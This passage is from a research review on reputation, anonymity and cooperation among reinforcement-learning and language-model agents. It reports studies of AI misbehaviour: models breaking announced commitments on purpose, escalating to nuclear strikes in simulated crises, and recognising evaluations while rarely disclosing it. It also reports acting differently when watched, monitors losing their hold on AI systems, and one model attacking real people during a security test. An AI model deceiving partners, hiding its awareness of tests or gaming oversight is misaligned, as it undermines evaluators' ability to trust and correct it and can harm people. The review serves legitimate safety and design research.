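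The researchers also tried adding to an agent's reward the payoff it would get from playing against itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, partly because the labels "good" and "bad" meant nothing to the agents in advance, so some learned to cooperate with partners labeled good and others with partners labeled bad. Combining this extra reward with only 5% fixed agents produced at least 90% cooperation.

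Cooperation was much harder when agents also had to learn how to rate each other. Even with half the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the extra reward raised this to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the agents settled on image scoring as their rating rule.

More recent work suggests that failure depends partly on the learning algorithm. Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that 500 Q-learners learned to cooperate under both Stern Judging and Simple Standing, with no built-in reward for good behavior. Once enough agents treated good and bad partners differently, the rest quickly followed. This took fewer agents under Stern Judging. Under image scoring, the population collapsed into defection. Algorithms did better when they adjusted their learning to how often each situation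 arose, so a lack of cooperation under one algorithm doesn't show that reputations are useless.

### What later methods added

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 study described earlier, introduced Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2). It places 400 agents on a grid, where each plays against its four neighbors. Every agent learns one policy for playing and another for rating its neighbors. LR2 multiplies part of each agent's game payoff by its reputation, which ranges from 0 to 1, so a higher reputation makes positive payoffs larger.

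The table shows the final share of cooperative choices. In Chicken, which the study calls the Snowdrift Game, cooperating means playing dove.

| Game | Agents see only neighbors' past moves | Agents see reputations | Reputations also affect reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, weak | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, stronger | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Chicken, weak | 50% | 99% | 100% |
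| Chicken, stronger | 49% | 98% | 99% |

If 98% of choices in Chicken are dove, both sides can play hawk in at most 2% of contests. Visible reputations can therefore coexist with very little escalation, at least when agents keep the same neighbors and fights do little damage, as they did here. Neighbors kept their places on the grid in all three versions, so this was not a test of anonymity.

Agents rated defectors below 0.1 and cooperators at about 0.75 in the hardest of the four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that the researchers examined closely. The researchers also penalized agents for disagreeing with others' ratings. A small penalty helped, but giving agreement as much weight as reward led to the least cooperation in that version.

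Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out a weakness in multiplying payoffs by reputation. Suppose half of an agent's payoff is multiplied by its reputation, and it loses 0.3 points by cooperating with a defector. The loss stays at 0.3 if the agent's reputation is 1, but shrinks to 0.15 if its reputation is 0. A good reputation therefore makes being exploited worse, which can discourage cooperation early in training, when many partners still defect.

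Their own method, COOPER, adds no reward for reputation. Each agent rates a partner by combining its neighbors' opinions with its own last two interactions with that partner, then uses the rating to choose an action. The algorithm trains the rating rule and the policy together on game rewards, with a penalty for straying far from the neighbors' average opinion. In groups of ten playing a game in which each donation takes less from the donor than it gives the recipient, COOPER agents cooperated more than LR2 agents or ordinary learners. Removing gossip reduced cooperation considerably, and removing direct experience eliminated it.

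In another test, which shows reputation-seeking quite clearly, Song and colleagues put a single COOPER agent among fixed agents that defected against anyone whose rating was 0.5 or lower. Each cooperative act raised the agent's rating by 0.25, so, ignoring gossip, it needed about three such acts to get a partner to cooperate. It learned to do this. In a mixed population, it also cooperated slightly less with agents that always cooperated, apparently exploiting them without damaging its reputation too much. A visible record can therefore make an agent behave well mainly where good behavior affects its rating.

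*Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) varied how far opinions spread through gossip. In one experiment, 15 agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of five, reshuffled every round. Agents without reputations always defected, while agents with reputations cooperated in about 95% of rounds, however far gossip spread.

The reward probably explains most of this. Every round, each agent received extra points equal to its reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1. Defecting against cooperators gained an agent 1 point in the game, but over time could lower the agent's reputation bonus by 2 points per round. Cooperating was therefore better for the agent even if no partner ever responded to its reputation.

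Gossip made more difference in Harvest, where ten agents collect apples that stop growing back if a patch is stripped bare. Agents can also fire a beam that temporarily removes another agent from play. Agents collected more than 110 apples each per episode with reputations, compared with about 50 without, and removed each other from play less often. Sharing opinions with everyone produced the largest harvest, but it was divided less equally than when opinions stayed private or spread only locally. Wu suggests that agents with bad reputations became targets for everyone and had trouble recovering.

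Another way to support cooperation is to let agents punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, combined punishment with public reputations and, in some versions, a choice of partner. Groups of five agents played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent from another pair (third-party punishment), or both.

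An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target had just defected, the environment gave the punisher some points back. When it gave back 7, for a net loss of 3, agents learned neither to punish nor to cooperate in any version. They learned to cooperate in every version when it gave back 12, for a net gain of 2. Punishing a defector also improved the punisher's reputation, and agents could choose partners by reputation, but this did not make up for even a small net loss. Without punishment or partner choice, agents that knew their partners' reputations and past moves all ended up defecting.

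Agents cooperated most when they could use both kinds of punishment, but these groups earned the least in total because they also kept punishing cooperators. Groups that chose their partners and used only direct punishment earned the most, although about 10% of their members kept defecting. A designer should therefore measure the loss from anonymity in points as well as in cooperation rates.

These experiments also suggest measuring cooperation before adding a mask, because if agents defect even with names and public records, there is no cooperation for the mask to reduce.

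### Keeping records of cooperation without records of fights

Punishment makes it difficult for a designer to keep the records that support cooperation while hiding those that reward toughness. When an agent gives up reward to attack a defector, it discourages defection, but it also shows everyone that it is willing to fight at a loss.

Refusing to cooperate with a defector is weak evidence that an agent would accept a loss in order to fight, because in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a defector earns more than cooperating. Reputation rules based on standing need only this mild punishment, so a system that records cooperation and justified refusals can support cooperation without revealing who wins or starts fights.

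There are at least four ways to separate the records.

| Option | What later partners can see | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record only moves in social dilemmas | Whether an agent cooperated, but not whether it punished or fought | Trained agents (Dasgupta and Musolesi) |
| Record whether punishment was justified | Whether the target had behaved badly | Trained agents (Dasgupta and Musolesi; Wu) |
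| Let records of fights expire | Only recent fights, with a longer record of cooperation | Theoretical models |
| Mask identities only in contests | Names and records in social dilemmas, but not in contests | Payoff calculations |

Dasgupta and Musolesi calculated reputations from agents' moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from their punishments, or from both. Using both led to the most cooperation. Using moves alone led to almost as much cooperation with third-party punishment and somewhat less with direct punishment. Reputations based only on punishment helped most during the first 500 episodes, but led to much less cooperation in the end.

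These tests used the version in which punishing a defector earned a net 2 points, so agents had a reason to punish even if nobody recorded it. When punishing was unprofitable, agents did not punish even with a full record. In this environment at least, recording punishments seems to have contributed little to cooperation. Designers who want agents to punish defectors may do better to reward them directly and not record the punishment.

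Even then, the attacked agent and any witnesses may remember the attack, so this option lowers the reward for toughness most in large pools.

**Recording whether a punishment was justified.** In the same experiments, cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1. Punishing a defector raised it by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. The penalty for punishing cooperators discourages unprovoked attacks, but a single total score can hide hostile behavior.

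| What the agent does in a round | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Cooperates and does not punish | +1 |
| Defects and punishes a defector | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| Cooperates and punishes a defector | +1 + 2 = +3 |
| Cooperates and punishes a cooperator | +1 − 3 = −2 |

An agent that defects and punishes other defectors gets the same score as a peaceful cooperator. A cooperator that punishes often scores higher than either. Separate scores for cooperation and punishment would avoid this confusion, but would also make fighters easier to identify.

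Wu's rule in Harvest was more cautious because an attack never raised the attacker's reputation. Firing at an agent in good standing lowered it, and firing at one in bad standing left it unchanged. Wu used this rule in all the versions with reputations, so the results don't show how much it contributed to the lower number of attacks.

Any record of justified punishment still lets an agent build a reputation for hitting back. Benard found that people became more aggressive when they could earn this kind of reputation. Agents may also learn to look for partners in bad standing, since attacking them is safe. The environment also needs a rule for what counts as justified, which is easy to write for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma but much harder for a long series of provocations.

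Dasgupta and Musolesi also found that cooperation broke down when agents could see reputations while deciding whether to punish. Cooperation was higher when they saw only what the two players had just done. A designer can therefore show an agent the act it is judging and withhold the target's reputation.

Letting records of fights expire limits *H* in the same way as a short episode does. With the Princeton payoffs and *D* = 0.3, an agent gains from a fight if the record lasts for three encounters, but not if it lasts for two.

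Records of cooperation may need to last longer than records of fights. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, one later refusal to cooperate cancels the gain from defecting. If the record makes 30% of partners refuse, the record must last at least four encounters to make defecting a net loss. With these values, the designer could keep records of fights for two encounters and records of cooperation for four or more.

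Letting records expire works only if partners respond weakly to a record of fighting. At *D* = 0.7, the agent earns 98 points from a single later encounter, more than the 90 it gave up, so even the shortest useful record rewards a fight. In theoretical models too, a record of only the last encounter was enough to increase fighting (Johnstone) and to sustain deterrence (Berger and De Silva). Expiry is therefore safer when a designer has measured *D* and keeps checking it during training.

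Agents could keep their names and cooperation records in social dilemmas but receive random names in contests. In principle, this would preserve all the cooperation that depends on reputation while preventing partners from linking a fight to its winner.

Like any mask in Chicken, this option may increase fighting, although the shared random signal described earlier could prevent that. It also requires the environment to keep the two kinds of encounter separate, which is impossible in games like Clean Up and Harvest, where agents can fine or attack each other while they share a resource. In those games, the designer has to choose what to record about each action instead.

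A designer can check any of these options by running the observer test from the previous section separately for cooperation and for fighting. If the separation works, agents should cooperate more when later partners will learn what they did, but fight equally often whether or not anyone will find out.

### How many contests make anonymity worthwhile

When selective records aren't practical, the designer has to compare the benefit of full anonymity with the cooperation it destroys. Suppose that hiding identities saves each agent 1 point per contest, by preventing fights meant to build a reputation, and loses it 2 points per social dilemma. These values are only illustrative. If a share *p* of all encounters are contests, anonymity improves the average payoff when

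*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 2,

which means that *p* has to be greater than two thirds. In 100 encounters with 70 contests, for example, an agent saves 70 points and loses 60. With 60 contests, it saves 60 and loses 80. A mask that applied only to contests would save the same 60 points without the loss, provided that it left cooperation unaffected.

More generally, if anonymity saves *S* points per contest and loses *L* points per social dilemma, it produces a net gain only when the share of contests exceeds *L*/(*S* + *L*).

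| Saved per contest (*S*) | Lost per social dilemma (*L*) | Contests must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% |

The first row applies to agents that defect even when everyone knows their record, so any reduction in fighting is a gain. If anonymity makes contests worse, as it does in the Chicken calculation for agents with settled roles, *S* is negative and anonymity can't be justified on these grounds, however large the share of contests.

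The designer can estimate *S* and *L* by training matched groups with and without names and comparing average payoffs in each kind of encounter. Both groups need the same mix of contests and dilemmas as the intended training, because agents may carry habits from one kind of encounter to the other. If each estimate in the two-thirds example could be off by half a point, the true threshold could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. The designer would then need more training runs to tell whether a setup with 70% contests is above or below the threshold.

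Encounters also have to be comparable in length. In Clean Up, each trained agent scored an average of 53 points less over a 1,000-step episode when agents were anonymous. If anonymity saved an agent 1 point per contest, it would need more than 53 contests for every such episode to come out ahead. The agents in Clean Up had a strong built-in reason to keep up with their group, so agents without one would probably lose less.

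Points in the game may also understate the harm the designer worries about. If a habit of fighting could do serious damage after training, the designer might count each point saved in contests as three, which lowers the threshold in the main example from 67% to 40%. That weight is a judgment about the agent's later use and can't be derived from the training results. The designer should choose it before seeing those results and report the unweighted threshold as well.

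Average payoffs can hide which agents lose out, as they did in Harvest, where the version with the largest harvest was also the least equal. Comparing the worst-off agents' payoffs with and without names would show whether anonymity protects them from bullying or takes away the cooperation they depend on.

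## Applying these choices to language-model agents

Most of the trained agents described so far began as untrained networks, so any tendency to protect their reputations had to come from the reward. A language model has been trained on text about reputation before it plays its first game, presumably including novels about honor, negotiating advice and decades of writing on nuclear deterrence. A prompt that mentions rivals and onlookers may be enough to make it act tough. The designer's choices then strengthen or weaken a tendency the model already has.

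Training with anonymous partners should somewhat weaken a model's tendency to fight at a loss. A model that fights strangers at a loss scores lower and gains nothing later, so the training algorithm makes fighting less likely. But this training gives the model no feedback on how fights with known rivals turn out, so it could learn to yield to strangers and still fight anyone it expects to meet again.

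To change how the model treats known rivals, a designer could keep names and public records in some training episodes but script every partner in them to ignore records of fights. *D* is then zero, so every costly fight is a net loss, even though the model sees the usual signs that its reputation is at stake. These partners could still respond to records of cooperation, which would preserve the model's motive to cooperate. This idea follows from the break-even condition, but no published experiment seems to have tried it.

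### Reputation in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides evidence that looking tough influences language models' choices. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed each other, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and each side saw the other's announcement and action only after the turn.

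The prompt listed what the opponent had announced and done in the last five turns. If the opponent had taken a nuclear-level action that went far beyond what it had announced, that betrayal stayed in the prompt for longer, with a weight that fell by about 15% per turn.

The models often wrote about their own credibility or their opponent's. Claude did so 9.2 times per game on average, Gemini 6.8 times and GPT-5.2 4.1 times. In one game, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". Every game had only two players, so no such rivals existed. But the scenario had told the declining power that backing down would trigger challenges around the world, so Claude was nearly repeating its instructions. The prompts also asked the models to rate their opponent's credibility every turn, so the counts partly reflect how Payne wrote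 the prompts.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. On the scale below, 100 is all-out conventional war, 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, median of the highest level reached in each game | 175 | 900 |
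| GPT-5.2, games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average action | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed much. The deadline may not be the whole reason, because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story.

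GPT-5.2 escalated more as the deadline approached. If it had escalated mainly to build a reputation, it should have escalated less, because fewer turns remained in which to benefit. The scoring rules offer a simpler explanation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in the same turn, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so escalation could win the game even against an opponent that remembered nothing. In the break-even condition, this means there was often no immediate loss *c* for the later benefits of a reputation to offset.

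The evidence that the models used reputations is somewhat better, since they cited their opponents' records when forecasting. In the last turn of one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it announced, and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the simulation's random accident rule turned into strategic nuclear war. But the forecasts may not have depended on the records the models cited.

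Payne also reports that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred them. But *D* is a difference, so estimating it also requires the rate at which opponents de-escalated after milder actions in the same position.

The simulations had no condition that removed memory or identity, so they can't show how much of the escalation depended on reputation. It would help to run separate tests that replay the same scenarios with an empty memory panel and a new opponent every turn, delete the sentences about watching allies and rivals, or run each story both with and without a deadline. With only 21 games, even large differences between models are uncertain, especially because the models played different mixes of scenarios.

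### Experiments that vary who can see what

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did vary how much agents could see of each other's contributions. They ran 108 games in which ten agents repeatedly chose what share of their wealth to put into a common pool. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally, so an agent got back 0.3 tokens for each token it contributed. In public games, agents saw what every other agent had contributed. In anonymous games, they saw only the group's average. Zero, one or two of the ten agents were bots that always contributed everything, and the others ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

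In the baseline condition, contributions fell by about 3.1 percentage points per round. Making contributions public canceled that decline almost exactly, which adds up to a difference of about 28 points by the tenth round. A single generous bot had nearly the same effect. But publicity both let agents see their partners' behavior and exposed their own, so the experiment can't separate reputation-seeking from reputation-using. The Zurich experiment separated them by hiding the two kinds of record independently.

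After ten rounds, each agent played once with nine "new strangers" and no bots, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Earlier play with generous bots made no significant difference overall. GPT-4.1 contributed very little, DeepSeek-V3 contributed about 4 tokens out of 10, and Gemini remained generous. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a norm. This is to be expected, because the experiment never changed the models' weights and then removed most of the text that had influenced them. The experiment did not test whether cooperation learned through training would carry over.

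GPT-4.1 was an exception. In public games with two bots, it tended to contribute more than it expected of others, and it was more generous to the strangers afterward. Hu and colleagues call it a chameleon that performed for its audience. Its generosity toward strangers doesn't fit that description well, because a purely strategic agent would have stopped being generous once nobody could reward it. The result also comes from only six of the 108 games, so it may not be robust.

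Jung and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, also included a fully anonymous game. Five agents each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other agent, and then the sequence repeated. An agent remembered its partner's moves during a match, but between matches it couldn't tell the other agents apart and saw only the group's totals of past cooperation and defection.

In some groups, the researchers told two of the five agents to keep cooperating even when others defected. This made the remaining agents cooperate more if they were reasoning models, and less if they were ordinary instruction-following models. The researchers did not test a version with named agents, so the experiment shows that agents can respond to cooperation under anonymity, but not how much anonymity weakens that response.

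The group totals also preserved a kind of shared reputation. Each agent made 40 of the 200 choices in a sequence, so an agent that switched from always cooperating to always defecting would have lowered the group's recorded cooperation rate by 20 percentage points. Designers who replace individual records with group averages can expect each agent in a small group to keep some influence over the average.

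Prompt wording also had a large effect in a separate test by Jung and colleagues. A reasoning model cooperated 53 points more often with generous opponents than with extortionate ones. The gap grew to 80 points after the researchers added one sentence saying that the best choice for a single round might not give the highest total score. The payoffs and rules stayed the same. So when a model behaves differently in two conditions set by prompts, a designer has to check that the wording didn't also change how far ahead the model was told to look.

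### Repetition, reputation and two alternatives

A public record may support less cooperation among language models than theory suggests. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation in four social dilemmas. Six language models were each told to maximize their own points and were paired in every combination. Without any such support, nearly all the models defected.

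Agents kept the same partners in the repetition setup, while in the reputation setup they got new partners every round and could read a record of those partners' past games. The simple record covered the partner's own recent rounds, and the fuller one added what the partner's earlier partners had done. In both setups, the game continued after each round with probability 0.8 and the history went back three rounds.

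The other two methods, mediation and contracts, don't require reputation. In mediation, an agent can let a mediator choose its move. The mediator follows a published plan that depends on which other agents have delegated, for example to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise. In contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on their actions. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

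| Method | Share of the possible gain from cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 23% |
| Reputation, simple record | 32% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

Agents in Tewolde and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma had an incentive to earn a good record. Cooperating gives up 1 point, and a partner's cooperation is worth 2 points. An action stays in the record for up to three later rounds, which have a 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 chance of being played, so it is on record for about 1.95 encounters on average. Cooperating for the sake of the record therefore raises an agent's expected score if it makes later partners at least 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that the fuller record can sustain cooperation among rational players if the game is likely enough to continue.

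The models usually defected against partners that had defected in the last round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Shorter histories and a lower chance of another round increased cooperation under reputation, although both reduce the reward for a good record. The break-even condition, which describes what would benefit an agent, may be a poor guide to what prompted models do.

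These games were social dilemmas, so they offer no direct evidence about toughness. They suggest that a designer who hides identities could recover cooperation through contracts or mediation. Contracts might also prevent fights. Suppose that, with the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a contract makes a hawk give 6 points to any dove it meets. The hawk ends up with −1 and the dove with 4. Playing dove is then better whatever the partner does, so nobody fights and each agent averages 0. That is better than the −0.77 expected from identical agents that can't recognize each other, but worse than the 1.5 average in a settled hierarchy.

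### Promises that agents break

Repeated play with memory doesn't reliably make language models more honest. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put groups of five agents through ten rounds of six games, using GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action publicly, acted, and then rated its trust in each of the others. Those ratings became part of its next prompt. The study covered 126 combinations of game and group, with 20 trials of each.

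| Model and game | Announcements broken in the first round | Later in the game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, contributing to a common pool | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering for a costly task | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth round |

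Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already written over 90% of the breaks into their private plans. These deviations therefore look deliberate, though Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

A broken announcement is also a poor measure of harm. When splitting the bill, Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. They broke 98% of their announcements and earned almost the full cooperative payoff. GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly as many, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned only the mutual-defection payoff. A designer who scores agents for keeping their word could therefore penalize a group that cooperates well.

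In groups that mixed models from different companies, some models treated announcements as commitments and others ignored them. The resulting payoff gaps lasted from the first round through the tenth. This resembles the problem of private conventions among separately trained agents, except that here the conventions came from each company's training rather than from games the agents had played together.

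All the groups had repeated play, memory and recognizable partners. The experiment shows how behavior changes as agents build up a history, but measuring how much of the change depends on that history would require a version with new partners each round.

### What prompting can't show about training

None of these experiments changed a model's weights. They tested how an already trained model behaves when its prompt mentions an audience or a partner's record. The results help estimate how a model would behave at the start of further training, but not how that training would change it. A model that now cooperates only in public might learn through reward to cooperate everywhere, or it might get better at detecting when it is in public.

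Tewolde and colleagues came a little closer by simulating selection, starting with equal numbers of each model and repeatedly increasing the share of those that scored well. This resembles the copying step in PBT, except that the models didn't change. With repeated play, the population rose from 59% to 99% of the possible gain from cooperation, while without any supporting mechanism cooperation fell further. The researchers couldn't apply the method to the reputation setups, so it is unclear whether selection would have improved the weakest results in the comparison.

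Experiments that train language models in games against other agents provide little evidence about partner sampling. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained models in pairs, and Tran and Yu trained theirs against a scripted rival. Neither experiment drew partners from a large pool or compared named partners with anonymous ones. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 studies that fine-tune models toward moral choices, but object that such methods depend on developers being willing to use them. The published evidence therefore covers prompted models with many kinds of partner and trained models with one partner each, so a designer who trains language models in a varied pool has to extrapolate from both.

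Language-model agents already respond to their partners' records, whereas untrained networks ignore them at first, and this difference probably matters for that extrapolation. In the single-round tests by Jung and colleagues, language models favored partners with high scores. Those scores measured cooperation, so the response to a record of fighting could be weaker, but it is unlikely to be zero. *D* should therefore be measured before training as well as during it.

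The other difference is how often a model tries fighting. Tran and Yu's models almost never started a price war, so they never learned to, while the models in the nuclear simulations escalated readily. The wording of the training environment may determine which behavior a designer gets, because models fight more in a scenario about rival powers than with a neutral table of payoffs, and so give the algorithm more fighting to reinforce.

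### What undoes anonymity after deployment

An agent trained with anonymous partners may be deployed where partners can recognize it. Companies often give a deployed agent a fixed name so that customers can find it again, and this alone raises *q* above zero for anyone who has dealt with it before. Long-term memory also raises *q*, since partners that keep notes can remember a fight for months. Public logs have the largest effect. If anyone can read what an agent did, *q* approaches 1 and random pairing no longer dilutes the reward for toughness.

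*H* also grows. In the Princeton example, two or three later encounters were enough to make up for the losses from a publicly recorded fight, and a popular agent might have that many within minutes. An agent whose weights no longer change won't learn from this new incentive. But a language model may work out the incentive from its prompt, and its developer may later train on transcripts from deployment, which would bring the incentive into training.

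Many copies of one model can also share a reputation. If partners know only which company's model they are dealing with, they judge each copy by what all the copies have done. Suppose the chance that a partner challenges a copy falls linearly with the number of the last 1,000 challenges that the copies fought, from 70% if they always yielded to 40% if they always fought.

| Challenges that the copies fight | How often partners challenge | Average payoff per encounter |
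|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 202 |
| 25% | 62.5% | 198 |
| 50% | 55% | 198 |
| 75% | 47.5% | 201 |
| 100% | 40% | 208 |

If every copy of a model always yields, a copy that fights once loses 90 points. The fight changes the copies' shared record by a tenth of a percentage point, which deters about 0.43 challenges before the fight drops out of the record. Deterring those challenges gains 60 points, spread over all the copies, so no single copy gains by fighting. But if every copy switches to fighting, the average payoff rises from 202 to 208.

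Small training updates would therefore tend to leave a yielding model unchanged, whereas a developer who compares two finished versions by their deployment results would choose the one that always fights. The exact numbers depend on how partners are assumed to respond, but the general problem doesn't. Choosing between model versions is an outer loop that can reward a shared reputation even if training never did. A developer can guard against this by checking how a version gets its results, including how often it fights when challenged, before choosing it.

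### Identifiers for accountability

There is still a strong case for giving deployed agents permanent identifiers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as tracking what agents do in use and, after an incident, understanding what happened. Both require knowing which agent acted. Someone cheated by an agent also needs a way to find the company behind it.

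But investigators and partners don't need the same information. The reward for toughness depends on what later partners know, so a log that only an operator, auditor or court can read leaves *q* unchanged. One workable arrangement would adapt Friedman and Resnick's scheme for internet users. A trusted intermediary would keep each agent's permanent identifier, give the agent a new random name for each task or marketplace, and link the name to the identifier after a complaint.

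The drawback of this approach is that partners can't avoid an agent that cheated elsewhere until the intermediary acts, and honest agents lose the benefit of a good history. Contracts with enforceable payments could replace some of that protection, as could the selective records described earlier, which show kept agreements but leave out fights. Public identifiers may still be the better choice where partners meet rarely and the intermediary responds slowly, because an agent that occasionally fights to look tough does less damage than one that cheats every stranger and disappears.

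The arrangement also fails if partners can recognize the agent in other ways. Language models have recognizable styles, and agents from one company may all open a negotiation with similar wording. The classifiers used to check a training mask can also be run on real transcripts to check a deployment mask.

### Agents that suspect a test

Tests for reputation-seeking compare how an agent behaves when later partners will learn what it did and when they won't. A language model may not believe that it is unobserved, even when later partners won't learn what it does. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models before release, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

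An agent may recognize a test without changing its behavior, so the effect on the results could be negligible or large. Suppose an agent fights 50% of challenges when it thinks later partners will find out and 30% when it thinks they won't. Suppose also that it suspects a test in some of the contests meant to be unobserved, and fights at the 50% rate in those.

| Unobserved contests in which suspicion changes its behavior | Measured difference (points) |
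|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 4 |

Detecting a difference of 4 points as reliably as one of 20 takes about 25 times as many training runs. An agent that suspects it is being tested could also fight less in both conditions, if it expects testers to disapprove of fighting. That would shrink the difference too and lower the overall fight rate, so the agent would look safe on both measures.

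Discarding the trials in which the agent mentions a test could still leave many that it recognized as tests without saying so. IAPS reports that, in the same AISI tests, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in only 2.3% of interactions that it knew it was being evaluated. If this rate and the 80% recognition rate applied to the same 1,000 trials, discarding the 23 disclosed cases would leave 977, of which the model would have recognized 777 as tests. Closer monitoring may not catch these cases. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that its pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

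A model's statement that a situation is simulated is also weak evidence that it would behave differently in a real one. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used simulations to replay an AISI security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside the exercise. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, for reasons that did not hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

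The same advice applies to tests of toughness. If an agent fights more when later partners will find out, the designer should take that seriously even if the agent remarks that the contest is only a game. The designer learns much less if the agent fights just as much either way. Similarly, the fictional states and scripted briefings in the nuclear simulations made it easy for a model to treat the crisis as a war game. That is a reason to doubt that it would escalate as readily elsewhere, but not to dismiss what it did.

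A designer can run the observer test at several levels of realism. If the difference it measures grows as the setting becomes more like ordinary use, the agents' suspicion that they were being tested was probably hiding it. After deployment, a platform could show agents' histories to partners in a random half of its low-stakes markets, tell the agents which kind of market they are in, and compare how they respond to challenges. This repeats the Zurich design with real work, where agents have less reason to suspect a test.
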